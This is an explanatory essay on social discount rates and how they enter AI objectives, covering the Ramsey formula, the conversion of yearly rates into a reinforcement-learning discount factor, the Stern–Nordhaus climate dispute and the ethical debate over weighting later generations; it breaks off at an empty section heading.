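# Descriptive and Prescriptive Discount Rates in AI Objectives

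## What a discount rate does and where it enters an AI objective

A discount rate is the percentage by which a decision-maker reduces the value of a future cost or benefit for each year of delay. Economists use it to convert effects that occur at different times into present values, which can be compared. The rate hardly matters for a project that pays back within three years, but it can determine whether one that pays back in a century is worth doing. This is why so much of the literature concerns climate policy, where the cost of cutting emissions falls now and most of the avoided damage is far in the future. Anyone who gives an artificial intelligence (AI) system a goal with long-range consequences also has to choose a discount rate, whether or not they realize it.

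Discounting reverses compound interest. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly rate. At 1.4% a year, $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today. At 5.5% it is worth about $4,700, roughly one-fiftieth as much. Economists have used rates close to both. Kelleher (2017), in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, puts the effective rate in Nicholas Stern's review for the British government at 1.4% and William Nordhaus's at roughly 6%.

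Small differences in the discount rate matter more the further ahead a payoff lies. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) calculated that one unit of money 50 years ahead has a present value of 0.61 at 1%, 0.14 at 4%, 0.08 at 5% and less than 0.01 at 10%, the official United States rate for twenty years. He found the step from 4% to 5% awkward because it changes the answer considerably, yet reasoning is unlikely to show which of the two rates is right.

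### The Ramsey formula

A later dollar can count for less because it is later, or because the person who receives it will be richer. To separate the two, write the wellbeing of society over time as a sum:

W = U(c₀) + U(c₁)/(1 + δ) + U(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

Here c is consumption per person in each year and U turns consumption into wellbeing. The pure rate of time preference, δ, is the yearly reduction in the weight of wellbeing merely because it comes later. One extra unit of consumption today adds U′(c₀) to the total, where U′ is marginal utility, the wellbeing from a little more consumption. The same unit in year t adds U′(cₜ)/(1 + δ)^t. The social discount rate r is the exchange rate between the two:

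(1 + r)^t = (1 + δ)^t × U′(c₀)/U′(cₜ)

Now suppose that marginal utility falls by about η per cent whenever consumption rises by 1 per cent, and that consumption grows at a yearly rate g. The ratio of marginal utilities becomes (1 + g)^(ηt), so 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η. For small percentages this is very nearly

r = δ + ηg

Economists call this the Ramsey formula, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. Arrow regards the ηg part as fairly uncontroversial because if later people will be better off, there is less reason to sacrifice for them. With his tentative figures of 1% for δ, 1.5 for η and 1.2% for growth, r is just under 3%. If the growth forecast rises to 2% and ethical views stay the same, r becomes 4%, and the present value of $1 million in a century drops from about $63,000 to about $20,000.

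A zero δ therefore does not mean a zero r. People regularly confuse the two in public debate. When Stern's review appeared, critics attacked its "zero or very-near-zero" discount rate, and the economist John Quiggin answered them on the blog Crooked Timber (2006). Stern's δ was only 0.1%, but with η at 1 and growth at 2%, Quiggin got a real rate of 2.1%. Allowing for inflation of 2.5% raised it to 4.6%, slightly above the 4.44% that ten-year US government bonds then paid. (With the same δ and η, growth of 1.3% gives the 1.4% that Kelleher reports.) One of the blog's readers took r for a discount rate on welfare, and Quiggin corrected him, explaining that r applies to money and δ to welfare.

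The wealth correction can also lower r. If the people who bear a future loss will be poorer than people today, g is negative for them, and r can fall below δ or even below zero.

### Descriptive and prescriptive rates

The formula does not specify where its numbers should come from. Arrow and five co-authors distinguished two possible sources in a 1996 chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) credit that chapter with introducing the distinction.

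On the descriptive approach, an analyst sets r from observed behaviour, usually market interest rates or returns on investment. The usual argument, based on opportunity cost, is that public investment displaces private investment and so ought to earn as much. Kelleher gives the example of a climate project that costs $100 and delivers $1,000 of benefits in 100 years. If the market pays 6%, those benefits are worth about $3 today and the project fails this test, since $100 left in the market would grow to roughly $34,000.

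In the prescriptive approach, which Arrow preferred to call ethical, the analyst argues for values of δ and η on moral grounds, then calculates r from them and a growth forecast. Even a prescriptive rate therefore depends partly on facts about the economy.

The two camps use the formula in opposite directions. A descriptivist such as Nordhaus starts with the observed r and, in Kelleher's phrase, tries to "back out" the δ and η that would yield it. But one observation cannot determine two unknowns. With growth at 2%, a market rate of 5.5% is equally consistent with a δ of 3.5% and an η of 1 or a δ of 0.5% and an η of 2.5. These pairs reflect quite different attitudes to later people, and if growth slows to 1%, the first gives a rate of 4.5% and the second 3%.

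Kelleher calls these labels "quite imperfect" because descriptivists make policy recommendations too. Someone who tells a government to discount at the market rate is doing more than describing the market, and needs to justify why public decisions should follow it.

Choosing an approach does not settle the rate either. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, from the same assessment as Arrow's chapter, gave 0.5% to 3% for rates built up from time preference and growth, and 3% to 6% for rates based on market returns. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) restated the earlier findings as around 2–3% for the prescriptive approach and at least 4% after tax for the descriptive one. The *Summary for Policymakers* predicted that the question would probably stay unresolved. According to an article published thirty years later by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, there was still no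 definitive answer in sight.

### Converting a yearly rate into γ

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Its designers usually write discounting as a factor, γ, that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent then maximises the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t. If a step lasts Δ years, an annual discount rate r corresponds to γ = (1 + r)^(−Δ), or equivalently r = γ^(−1/Δ) − 1.

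| γ | Length of a step | Value left after one year | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | one day | 2.6% | about 3,800% |
| 0.999 | one day | 69% | about 44% |
| 0.999853 | one day | 94.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.999946 | one day | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.999962 | one day | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | one year | 99% | 1.0% |

A γ therefore tells us how heavily the future is discounted only if we know the step length. With yearly steps, a γ of 0.99 is a discount rate of about 1% a year, which is low by economists' standards. With daily steps, the same γ removes nearly all weight from anything beyond a few months. Small differences in a daily γ also matter, since the values for annual rates of 1.4% and 5.5% differ by only about 0.0001. Even rounding can change the rate. A rate of 2% a year requires a daily γ of about 0.99995, but a γ of exactly 0.99995 gives a rate of 1.8%.

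If the reward is measured in money or consumption, γ corresponds to r. If it is measured in wellbeing, γ corresponds to δ, and the allowance for future wealth should come from how the reward depends on consumption. A designer who applied a market rate of 5.5% to wellbeing would therefore correct for wealth twice. With η at 1 and growth at 2%, the effective rate on money would be about 7.6%, and $1 million in a century would be worth around $650 today instead of $4,700.

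### Where the rate gets in

A discount rate can enter an AI objective as the discount factor γ in the learning problem or as a parameter in an economic model that the system optimises. It can also enter through a written instruction, or through training that leaves the system with time preferences nobody chose.

#### An explicit γ

In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) express the moral theory that only outcomes matter as a formula that selects the action with the highest expected value summed over all future times. The value at each successive time step is multiplied by a further factor of γ, the discount factor. Only immediate consequences count when γ = 0, and every moment counts equally when γ = 1. Card and Smith say reasonable people might disagree about the discount factor, as well as about the value of outcomes and their probabilities.

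*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) includes an example in which a difference in γ alone reverses the ranking of two activities. Work gives a reward of 0.3 per step with a γ of 0.9, and play gives 0.5 per step with a γ of 0.5. An endless stream of equal rewards R is worth R/(1 − γ), so endless work is worth 3 and endless play is worth 1, although play gives the larger reward at every step.

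In a case like this, γ is part of the definition of the task. But as Pitis notes, researchers have also treated discounting as a way to make learning easier (optimisation) or keep it from fitting noise (regularisation). With γ at 1, an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, and the agent cannot rank two infinite totals. A γ below 1 keeps the total finite when rewards are bounded. A lower γ also speeds up calculation. In value iteration, a standard method that updates its estimates in repeated sweeps, the worst-case error shrinks by a factor of γ per sweep. Cutting the error to 1% of its starting size takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, about 460 at 0.99, and about 85,000 at the daily γ that matches 2% a year. Estimates of distant rewards also tend to be noisy, so a learner with little data may do better if it gives those rewards less weight than the real objective would.

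A designer who picks a discount factor of 0.99 just to stabilise training has expressed no considered view about the future, and it would be a mistake to cite the number as one. But the optimisation is the same whatever the motive. If each step is a day, a consequence one year away gets 2.6% of the weight of an immediate one.

Card and Smith also say that discounting is difficult to avoid in practice, because the effects of an action become harder to predict the further ahead one looks. But their formula already weights each outcome by its probability, so a γ below 1 used only to account for this uncertainty risks counting it twice.

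#### A parameter in a planning model

According to Kelleher, climate economists list the technically feasible consumption paths, rank them by a discounted sum of wellbeing and call the highest-ranked path optimal. They then work back from that path to emissions and to policies such as a carbon tax. An AI system could take over the search without anyone changing δ. It would then find the best plan for the δ already in the model, and a more capable optimiser would not correct a badly chosen δ.

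According to the IPCC, human analysts typically run their studies at several discount rates. This offers some protection, but a system that returns a single best plan omits the check unless someone asks for it. The IPCC also warns that a social discount rate assumes that every effect has an equivalent in consumption, which is hard to find for some losses and perhaps ethically wrong to assign to others. An objective that combines money with lives or species needs that conversion before r has a clear meaning.

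#### A written instruction

An instruction can specify a discount rate, but ordinary language is more likely to express a principle. "Give future generations equal weight" could mean setting either δ or r to zero. With η at 1 and growth at 2%, $1 million in a century is worth about $138,000 today if δ is zero, and the full $1 million if r is zero. "Use a market rate" is also ambiguous. The IPCC values the same sum at around $52,000 at a 3% rate and around $3,000 at 6%, and both rates lie within the market range in the earlier summary.

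Some rules imply a discount rate without stating one. Arrow's example is nuclear waste policy, which requires a very small probability of rupture over the next ten thousand years. Even a modest discount rate would give almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away, so the requirement makes sense only with practically no discounting. An AI system that had to satisfy such a rule and also minimise discounted cost would be weighing the future in two incompatible ways.

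#### Preferences that nobody set

An objective can imply a discount rate through what its designers measure and when they stop measuring. Card and Smith find this in the criteria that machine-learning researchers use to judge whether a system treats groups fairly. For a system that approves loans, one criterion compares approval rates between groups, and another compares those rates only among people who will repay. Neither criterion measures whether a loan later pays for an education or ends in financial ruin. Card and Smith observe that criteria of this type cover only the immediate consequences of each decision, which is "equivalent to using a discount factor of 0". The researchers may well have hoped for long-run benefits, but their criteria don't measure them.

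Learned behaviour can also imply a discount rate. If a system consistently picks $100 now over $110 in a year, its choices imply a rate above 10% a year, even though that rate isn't written in its code. Researchers have begun to measure implied rates in language models by offering them choices like this one.

When a language model is trained with each word of an answer as a step, γ governs how much credit an early word gets for a reward that arrives at the end of the answer. It does not govern how the model weighs the year 2126 against next week, so it is a poor guide to the time preferences in the model's answers. A developer can set γ to 1, which removes discounting from the training objective, and still end up with a model that recommends quick returns. That preference must then come from the texts the model learned from, the people or programs that graded its answers, or the written specification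 they graded against.

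## Model comparisons: the Stern–Nordhaus dispute

In October 2006 Nicholas Stern's team published its review of climate economics and called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale University, a pioneer of models that join the climate to the world economy, had long recommended a "policy ramp", with controls that start low and tighten over decades. Yet Dasgupta (2008) points out in *Discounting climate change* that both expected people to keep getting richer for a century even without climate policy. Their models were also similar in structure. The dispute is therefore a fairly good test of how much the discount rate alone changes the advice.

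Stern wanted to hold carbon dioxide at 450 to 550 parts per million, and his carbon price was about $85 per ton if emissions continued unchecked. Most earlier studies had used market interest rates and arrived at around 700 parts per million and a price well under $20, according to the economist Cameron Hepburn in Resources magazine.

### Two sets of inputs

| | Stern Review | Nordhaus, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
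| Pure rate of time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth (g) | about 1.3% | about 2%, implied by the other figures |
| Social discount rate (r) | about 1.4% | about 5.5% |

Stern's 1.4% is an average, because growth varied between regions and across the thousands of runs of his model. Nordhaus's rate also depends on the growth forecast. *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy* (Espagne, Perrissin Fabert et al., 2012) assigns both sides growth of 1.3% over the century, which lowers Nordhaus's r to 4.1%.

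On those figures, the two rates are 2.7 percentage points apart. The difference in δ accounts for 1.4 points and the difference in η for the other 1.3. Most of the public dispute was about δ, which accounts for only about half of the gap.

Stern defended his δ on ethical grounds. He argued that a future generation, if it will exist, has the same claim on our attention as the present one, so the only reason to give its wellbeing less weight is that it might not exist. Espagne and colleagues point out that a δ of 0.1% corresponds to a 90.5% chance that humanity survives the next hundred years. If Nordhaus's 1.5% were an extinction risk, the chance would be 22%, which they consider far too pessimistic. Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that his model would reproduce observed returns on capital, because a climate investment has to compete with other investments. He did not intend δ as an extinction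 risk, and he wrote that rates philosophers or governments recommend on ethical grounds were irrelevant to the choice.

### Running one model with the other's numbers

Nordhaus's Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE) divides each period's output between consumption, ordinary investment and emissions cuts to maximize the discounted sum of wellbeing. Emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later output. The model's optimal carbon price is the one at which the cost of avoiding another ton of emissions equals the discounted damage that ton would cause.

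In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus changed only δ and η in DICE, keeping its climate science, damages and technology the same. With Stern's values, the near-term carbon price rose roughly tenfold. When he then kept δ at 0.1% but raised η until the model's return on capital matched the market again, the price fell nearly to its original level.

The run with Stern's values shows that changing the two parameters is enough to turn a gradual policy into an urgent one, with no new climate science. Press coverage had suggested instead that the review's case rested on better climate models. Dasgupta also rejects that account, and his evidence, a 1992 book by William Cline, doesn't depend on DICE. Cline used nearly the same δ and η with the climate science of the time and also found that aggressive cuts were worthwhile. In his central case, the benefits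 were about 1.3 times the costs.

The recalibrated run shows that Stern's policy depends on the low η as well as the near-zero δ, because together they make r low. But Nordhaus's two market calibrations, like any two different pairs of δ and η fitted to one market rate, give different values of r when growth changes. The figures below come from the Ramsey formula and assume constant growth, whereas growth varies in DICE.

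| δ and η | r at 2% growth | $1 million in a century | r at 1% growth | $1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% and 2 (Nordhaus) | 5.5% | $4,700 | 3.5% | $32,000 |
| 0.1% and 1 (Stern) | 2.1% | $125,000 | 1.1% | $335,000 |
| 0.1% and 2.7 (recalibrated) | 5.5% | $4,700 | 2.8% | $63,000 |

If growth halves, the distant million is worth twice as much under the recalibrated parameters as under Nordhaus's. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, the discount rate would be −2.6% under the recalibrated parameters and −0.5% under Nordhaus's. A policy can therefore have the same value under both pairs of parameters if the future is prosperous, but very different values if it is bad.

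Matching the market also assumes that the market return is the right target. In *Climate Economics* (2008), Heal notes that the discount rate equals the return on capital only if markets are perfect, which requires, among other things, that there be no uncorrected side effects such as pollution. Climate change is a very large side effect of this kind.

### A small loss two centuries away

Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's parameters lead to absurd demands. He asked how much people should pay now, in a single payment, to remove a newly discovered wrinkle in the climate system that would do no harm for two hundred years and then take 0.1% of the world's consumption every year forever.

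With Stern's parameters they should give up as much as 56% of a year's consumption. When η is 1, losing 0.1% of consumption reduces wellbeing by the same amount whether a person is rich or poor, so future wealth doesn't change the weight of the loss. Only δ reduces that weight, and by only 0.1% a year. The endless series of small losses adds up to about 0.82 units of wellbeing. Under logarithmic utility, which corresponds to η = 1, giving up 56% of one year's consumption produces the same loss.

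For a person who now consumes $10,000 a year, this means living on $4,400 for a year. If growth continues at 1.3%, people in two hundred years will each consume about $132,000 a year, and the wrinkle will cost each of them $132 a year. With Nordhaus's δ and η and the same growth, the person today should pay at most about $1.40.

The huge payment requires both a low δ and a low η, so the example doesn't quite refute a near-zero δ. If δ stays at 0.1% and η rises to about 3.1, which gives the same r as Nordhaus's parameters at this growth rate, the payment is again between $1 and $2. The huge payment also requires the losses to continue forever. About half of the 0.82 comes from losses more than 890 years away, and nobody can credibly forecast consumption that far ahead, or even whether there will be consumers.

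Critics charge that a low discount rate asks too much of present people. They argue that if our much poorer ancestors had discounted as Stern does, they would have had to cut their own consumption for our benefit. Hepburn, defending Stern's side, replies in an article in Resources that they would have had to save more, "but not ruinously so", once we allow for how much richer technological progress has made us. He also argues that the analysis of a global problem should be impartial between people born at different times, just as it should be between Chinese and Americans. These arguments defend the principle but do not make the 56% any easier to accept, and a supporter of Stern's exact numbers still has to accept it or explain which assumption in the example is wrong.

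### Was Stern's η too low?

Dasgupta thought Stern's value of 1 for η was too low. He treats η as a measure of how much society dislikes inequality and risk in consumption. When η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. When η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and when η is 3, an eighth. Someone who cares a lot about the gap between rich and poor should therefore hesitate to ask people today to make sacrifices for richer successors, even if they give both generations' wellbeing equal weight.

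A simple savings model shows how demanding an η of 1 can be. Suppose capital earns a constant 4%, population is steady and there is no technological progress, so that the economy grows only through saving. If people save a share s of income, growth is 4% × s. On the best path the return on capital equals δ + ηg, so

s = (4% − δ)/(η × 4%)

With δ at 0.1% and η at 1, the best savings rate is 97.5%, but nobody thinks a society should live on 2.5% of its income. The rate falls to about 49% if η is 2 and to about 33% if η is 3.

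The model overstates how much each generation should save because it leaves out the technological progress on which Hepburn's reply depends. When progress makes later people richer anyway, saving for them does less good. Still, the example shows that equal concern for all generations doesn't settle how much each should give up, and that much of the answer depends on η.

A higher η can favour early action as well as delay. It lowers the value of benefits that go to richer people, but it also raises the weight of outcomes in which people end up poor. Cline's case for aggressive action relied on the second effect. He gave extra weight to high-damage cases even though he expected the future to be much richer. The standard utility function uses η for aversion to both inequality and risk, so an analyst cannot raise one without raising the other. The recalibrated DICE run follows a single forecast,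 so it shows only the effect of inequality aversion.

Kelleher suspects that Stern and Dasgupta were partly answering different questions. In his reading, Stern ranks futures by how much good they contain, while Dasgupta wants to rank them by every ethical consideration, including what one generation may fairly demand of another. The two rankings can require different parameters, although both economists wrote as if there were one correct social discount rate.

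### Technology, climate sensitivity and damages

Nordhaus varied only δ and η in his re-runs, but his and Stern's analyses differed in other inputs too. Espagne and colleagues rebuilt both positions in a single model, called RESPONSE, and identified two further disagreements.

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about the cost of cutting emissions. Nordhaus assumed that the technology needed to eliminate the last ton of carbon dioxide cost $1,200 per ton in 2005 and would still cost $950 in 2100. Stern expected rapid progress, with the average cost of a cut falling from $61 per ton in 2015 to $22 in 2050 even as the cuts became much deeper. To reproduce this, Espagne and colleagues had to make costs fall by about 5.2% a year, compared with 0.25% for Nordhaus. At those rates, eliminating the last ton in 2050 would cost about $120 under Stern's assumptions and $1,070 under Nordhaus's.

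Stern and Nordhaus also differed on climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The model uses 3°C for Nordhaus and 4°C for Stern, whose review gave more weight to feedbacks that amplify warming. On the same emissions path, the higher sensitivity raises damage in 2100 from 2.5% of output to almost 4%.

Espagne and colleagues gave each of the three inputs two possible values and ran all eight combinations. The discount rate significantly affected the carbon price but could not by itself explain the difference in recommended policy. They then varied more inputs and found that beliefs about growth, technical progress, climate sensitivity and the shape of the damage function mattered as much as beliefs about δ.

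This finding is compatible with Nordhaus's re-runs. Changing the discounting parameters is enough to transform the advice from DICE, but changing other inputs can do so too. The study also has limits as a test of δ. RESPONSE fixes η at 1, so Espagne and colleagues had to raise Nordhaus's δ from 1.5% to 2.8% to keep his overall rate. The effect they attribute to pure time preference therefore includes the disagreement about η. Growth also affects r through the Ramsey formula, so part of its influence comes through discounting. Their version of Nordhaus's position yields only about half the policy effort he recommended.

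*Beyond the Stern Review* also calls the wider debate partly misplaced. It argues for more attention to preferences for the environment itself and to governments' ability to revise a policy as they learn. DICE and Stern's model, PAGE, both treat climate policy as a one-time decision.

The shape of the damage function is especially questionable. Kelleher's *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus* (2019) quotes a calculation by Simon Dietz and Stern that the usual settings in DICE require about 18°C of warming to halve world output, which they call implausible. Changing δ cannot fix this, because even an undiscounted sum will look small if the model leaves out most of the harm.

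### What Nordhaus's optimum describes

Kelleher argues that Nordhaus's figures are a conditional forecast of how countries would behave. Each country now has little reason to cut emissions, since it pays the whole cost of its cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. Nordhaus infers from market returns how governments trade present against future consumption, then calculates what they would do about the climate, with the preferences they already have, if they could overcome this free-riding problem. Nordhaus himself says he designed the parameters "to provide the most accurate projections rather than to be normative".

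Nordhaus nevertheless called the resulting path "optimal" and "economically desirable". Kelleher objects that such a forecast gives no reason to think the path is the best one. In a less widely read 2013 paper, Nordhaus conceded that without stronger ethical assumptions his optimum has "no compelling normative properties". At a 2012 symposium, he had also said that if he could start again, he would separate the task of removing the waste that unpriced emissions cause, which he would call climate policy, from the task of deciding how to share the gains between generations, which he would call distributional policy.

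The market rate is useful for the first task. Nordhaus imagines that present people pay for emissions cuts, borrow enough to compensate themselves and leave the debt to later generations. If each cut earns at least the market return, later people can repay the debt from the benefits and nobody loses. Some of the cuts that Stern's parameters justify would earn less than the interest on the debt, so they would fail this test. But passing the test shows only that nobody would lose if the borrowing took place. The test doesn't show that later people should pay, or that cuts that fail it are wrong.

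The distinction also applies to an AI system that plans policy. If its designer copies δ and η from Nordhaus's DICE into the objective, the system will maximise a model of what governments already tend to choose. That may be what the designer wants from a forecasting tool. But if the system is meant to recommend what governments ought to do, copying those values is an ethical choice, and the designer needs a reason for it.

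### DICE since 2007

Nordhaus has since updated his 2007 parameters. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, a working paper on the DICE-2023 model, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) set δ at 1.0% and η at 1.5. The discount rate averages 3.9% over 2020–2100, down from 4.2% in the 2016 version, and declines from 4.5% in 2020 to 3.4% in 2100. At the average rate, $1 million of damage in 2100 is worth about $47,000 in 2020, compared with $14,000 at 5.5% and $329,000 at Stern's 1.4%. When Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) published the study in a journal, they listed the treatment of risk among the major changes to the model, so these figures should be read as those of the working paper.

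The method is still descriptive. Barrage and Nordhaus cut δ from 1.5% to 1.0% and raised η slightly, from 1.45, to lower the model's real interest rate in line with the recent fall in market rates. They say they take no view on whether the resulting distribution between generations is desirable, and compare themselves to a marine biologist, who normally passes no moral judgement on what whales eat. Yet the lower δ raises the weight on wellbeing in a hundred years' time from 23% to 37%. Later people get over half as much weight again because financial markets changed, although nobody had offered a new argument about what those people are owed.

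The optimal policy in DICE-2023 allows less warming than in the previous version, and the social cost of carbon is much higher. The new discount rate explains only part of the change. Barrage and Nordhaus also nearly doubled the damage coefficient, so 3°C of warming now reduces output by about 3.1%. Attributing the whole change to discounting would repeat the mistake that Espagne and colleagues found in the original debate.

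These comparisons cannot establish the right discount rate, because DICE takes δ and η as inputs. A modeller can measure how strongly the resulting policy responds to them. Better data could correct a growth forecast or a damage estimate, but not determine whether wellbeing in a century deserves 23% or 90% of the weight of wellbeing today. Nordhaus's objection that Stern's parameters would have people give up 56% of a year's consumption is an ethical argument, because it relies on a judgement about what is reasonable to ask of them. He made it even though he regarded ethical reasoning about discount rates as largely irrelevant.

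## Ethical argument: should later people count for less?

Philosophers and economists have debated what present people owe to later ones since the nineteenth century, mostly by arguing about δ. Many of them think δ should be zero. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey, Arthur Pigou and Robert Solow among the earlier supporters of that view and John Broome among the recent ones.

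### The case for a zero δ

The argument starts from impartiality, the view that a given amount of wellbeing matters equally, whoever enjoys it. Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought it arbitrary to leave the pleasure of any sentient being out of the total. But the premise doesn't require utilitarianism. Someone who gives extra weight to people whose lives go badly can still accept that two equally well-off people count equally.

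The next premise is that a date is not a relevant difference between people. Greaves gives the example of curing a person's headache in different years, while the person's psychology, circumstances and what they deserve stay the same. It is hard to see why the cure should be worth more in one year than in another. Ramsey thought this was obvious. In 1928 he called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Dasgupta points out that Ramsey stated this belief without arguing for it, but also finds the philosophers' position hard to rebut.

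Finally, anything that usually accompanies a later date, such as greater wealth or greater uncertainty, is counted separately in the calculation. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, cites Derek Parfit's point that a weight can vary with time even though its justification concerns something merely correlated with time. Once an analyst has accounted for wealth in ηg and uncertainty in the probabilities, there is nothing left for δ to represent.

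This conclusion is about public decisions. Ramsey had told the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, that he discounted the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal rate in the talk and society's rate in the paper. A person can be impatient about her own life and still think a government should weigh generations equally.

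Greaves also reports an argument by Tyler Cowen that uses the Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live in this century with a wellbeing of 100 or in the next with 110, and nobody else is affected. By the Pareto principle, the later life is better. But with δ at 1.5%, 110 units a century from now count as about 25, so the earlier life has the higher discounted total even though it is worse for Sarah. Few people could live in either century (a frozen embryo is perhaps the nearest case). The example shows that discounting can conflict with the Pareto principle, but a determined defender of δ could accept that.

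Discounting wellbeing by a fixed percentage each year also has implausible implications for the past. If the yearly reduction applies to all of history, earlier wellbeing counts for more than present wellbeing. At 1.5% a year, a death in 1526 would be about 1,700 times as bad as an identical death today.

Starting the reduction at the present avoids this, but judgements change as the present moves. Greaves imagines Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but discounts future pleasure by 60% a day. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday (0.4) to two on Wednesday (2 × 0.16 = 0.32). By Wednesday he no longer discounts either day, so he wishes he had waited, as he could have predicted on Monday. Predictable regret is arguably a mild fault, since Ben never tries to reverse his choice while he still can.

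### What equal weight would cost the present

Arrow objected that impartiality would demand too much of people alive now. Greaves reports Arrow's calculation that, on plausible-looking assumptions, a zero δ would require them to save over two thirds of their income. The simple savings model from the Stern–Nordhaus dispute explains a figure of this size. When δ is zero, the model's best savings rate is 1/η regardless of the return on capital, so Arrow's η of 1.5 gives two thirds.

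To see why the optimal savings rate is so high in this model, suppose capital earns 4% a year, so that $1 saved today grows to about $50 in a century. If people save two thirds of their income, they get richer by about 2.7% a year. People a century later are then about 14 times richer, and with η at 1.5 an extra dollar is worth about one-fiftieth as much to them. The 50-fold return offsets this, so saving another dollar does as much good as spending it. At any lower savings rate, later people would be less rich, and saving another dollar would do more good than spending it.

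Critics of utilitarianism make a similar complaint about its demands within one generation, where it requires the rich to give most of their wealth to the very poor. Greaves considers the complaint more compelling between generations, where people must sacrifice for later generations who would be richer than them anyway.

There are two ways to lower the savings rate without changing the model. Arrow's objection suggests raising δ, whereas Dasgupta would keep δ near zero and raise η. Either can bring saving down to 25% of income:

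| | Raise δ | Raise η |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | δ = 2.5%, η = 1.5 | δ = 0, η = 4 |
| Best savings rate | 25% | 25% |
| Growth | 1% | 1% |
| Weight of wellbeing in a century | 8.5% | 100% |
| r if consumption instead shrinks by 1% a year | 1% | −4% |

The present generation makes the same sacrifice in both cases. But like Nordhaus's two market calibrations, the pairs diverge if later people turn out to be poor, and only the higher δ still makes them count for less. If the complaint is that the poor should not have to support the rich, η is the parameter that expresses it.

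Hepburn pointed out that impartiality also demands less saving if technological progress makes later people richer whether or not anyone saves. Suppose, in the standard textbook model, that such progress raises incomes by 2% a year, capital earns 30% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. With η at 1.5 and δ at zero, the best long-run savings rate is then about 26% of output, including replacement of worn-out capital. Raising δ to 1.5% lowers the rate only to 22%, so impartiality isn't very demanding on these assumptions.

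Dasgupta deliberately leaves free progress out of his model. His "capital" includes skills, knowledge and health, so he treats progress as the result of investment in them. This choice is reasonable, but it means that the alarming savings rates include spending on schools, research and medicine. A society that saves half its income in this broad sense is less austere than one that puts half its income in the bank.

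### Choosing η

Two people who accept a zero δ can still recommend very different discount rates. If growth is 2%, an η of 1 gives an r of 2%, and an η of 3 gives 6%. Mintz-Woo puts the usual range at 0 to 1.5% for δ and 0.5 to 4 for η. Philosophers have paid far more attention to δ, although at 2% growth, varying δ across its range changes r by 1.5 percentage points, while varying η changes it by 7.

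If η is zero, an extra dollar is worth the same to a billionaire as to a beggar, and only total consumption matters. As η grows without limit, only the worst-off generation matters. Ethicists look for a value in between by testing their intuitions on simple cases.

The economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket and asked how much could leak before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. In Greaves's version, someone with £100,000 gives up £40,000, but only £10,000 reaches someone with £20,000. Anyone who thinks this leaves the world neither better nor worse must accept an η of about 1.2.

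Dasgupta compares two people who consume $360 and $36,000 a year. With η at 1, losing 1% of consumption is equally bad for both. With η at 2, the poor person's loss of $3.60 is as bad as the rich person losing half of their consumption, and with η at 3 it is as bad as the rich person losing 93%. He suspects that few people would accept even the trade-off at 2. He doesn't lower his η in response, because he thinks people's answers also reflect worries about incentives. Instead he relies on the savings model, which led him to favour 2 to 3 or more. Testing η on transfers between living people therefore supports a lower value than testing it on saving.

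This may be because people have several reasons to dislike inequality, and not all of them apply between generations. Greaves notes that poor people suffer partly from being excluded by the richer society around them. The wealth of people in 2126 doesn't exclude anyone from society in 2026. Someone could consistently want heavy redistribution today and care much less about equality across centuries, but a model with one η cannot represent that view. Some economists use separate parameters for risk and for each kind of inequality. John Harsanyi argued that attitudes to risk and to inequality are closely linked, so it is disputed whether a rational person can vary these parameters freely.

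Estimates of η from behaviour also vary. According to Greaves, people's insurance choices imply an η between 2 and 4. British income tax implied almost 2 in 1973–4 but only 1.3 to 1.4 in the late 1990s, assuming the government meant to take an equal amount of wellbeing from each taxpayer. It would be odd if a change in tax policy altered what one generation owes another. Dasgupta also calls it "neither good economics nor good philosophy" to take η from consumer behaviour but ignore that behaviour when choosing δ, as Cline and Stern did.

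Dasgupta discusses a further difficulty, raised by Thomas Schelling. Average consumption in rich countries is about 20 times that in poor ones, so with η at 3 an extra dollar does 8,000 times as much good in a poor country. Yet rich countries give very little foreign aid. If they don't act on this concern for poor people now, it seems strange to invoke it for poor people in the future. Dasgupta answers that rich countries are responsible for much of the climate damage that later people will suffer, while present poverty has many causes. This is a good reason to treat the two groups differently, but it depends on who caused the harm, which η doesn't measure.

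### Favouring one's own generation

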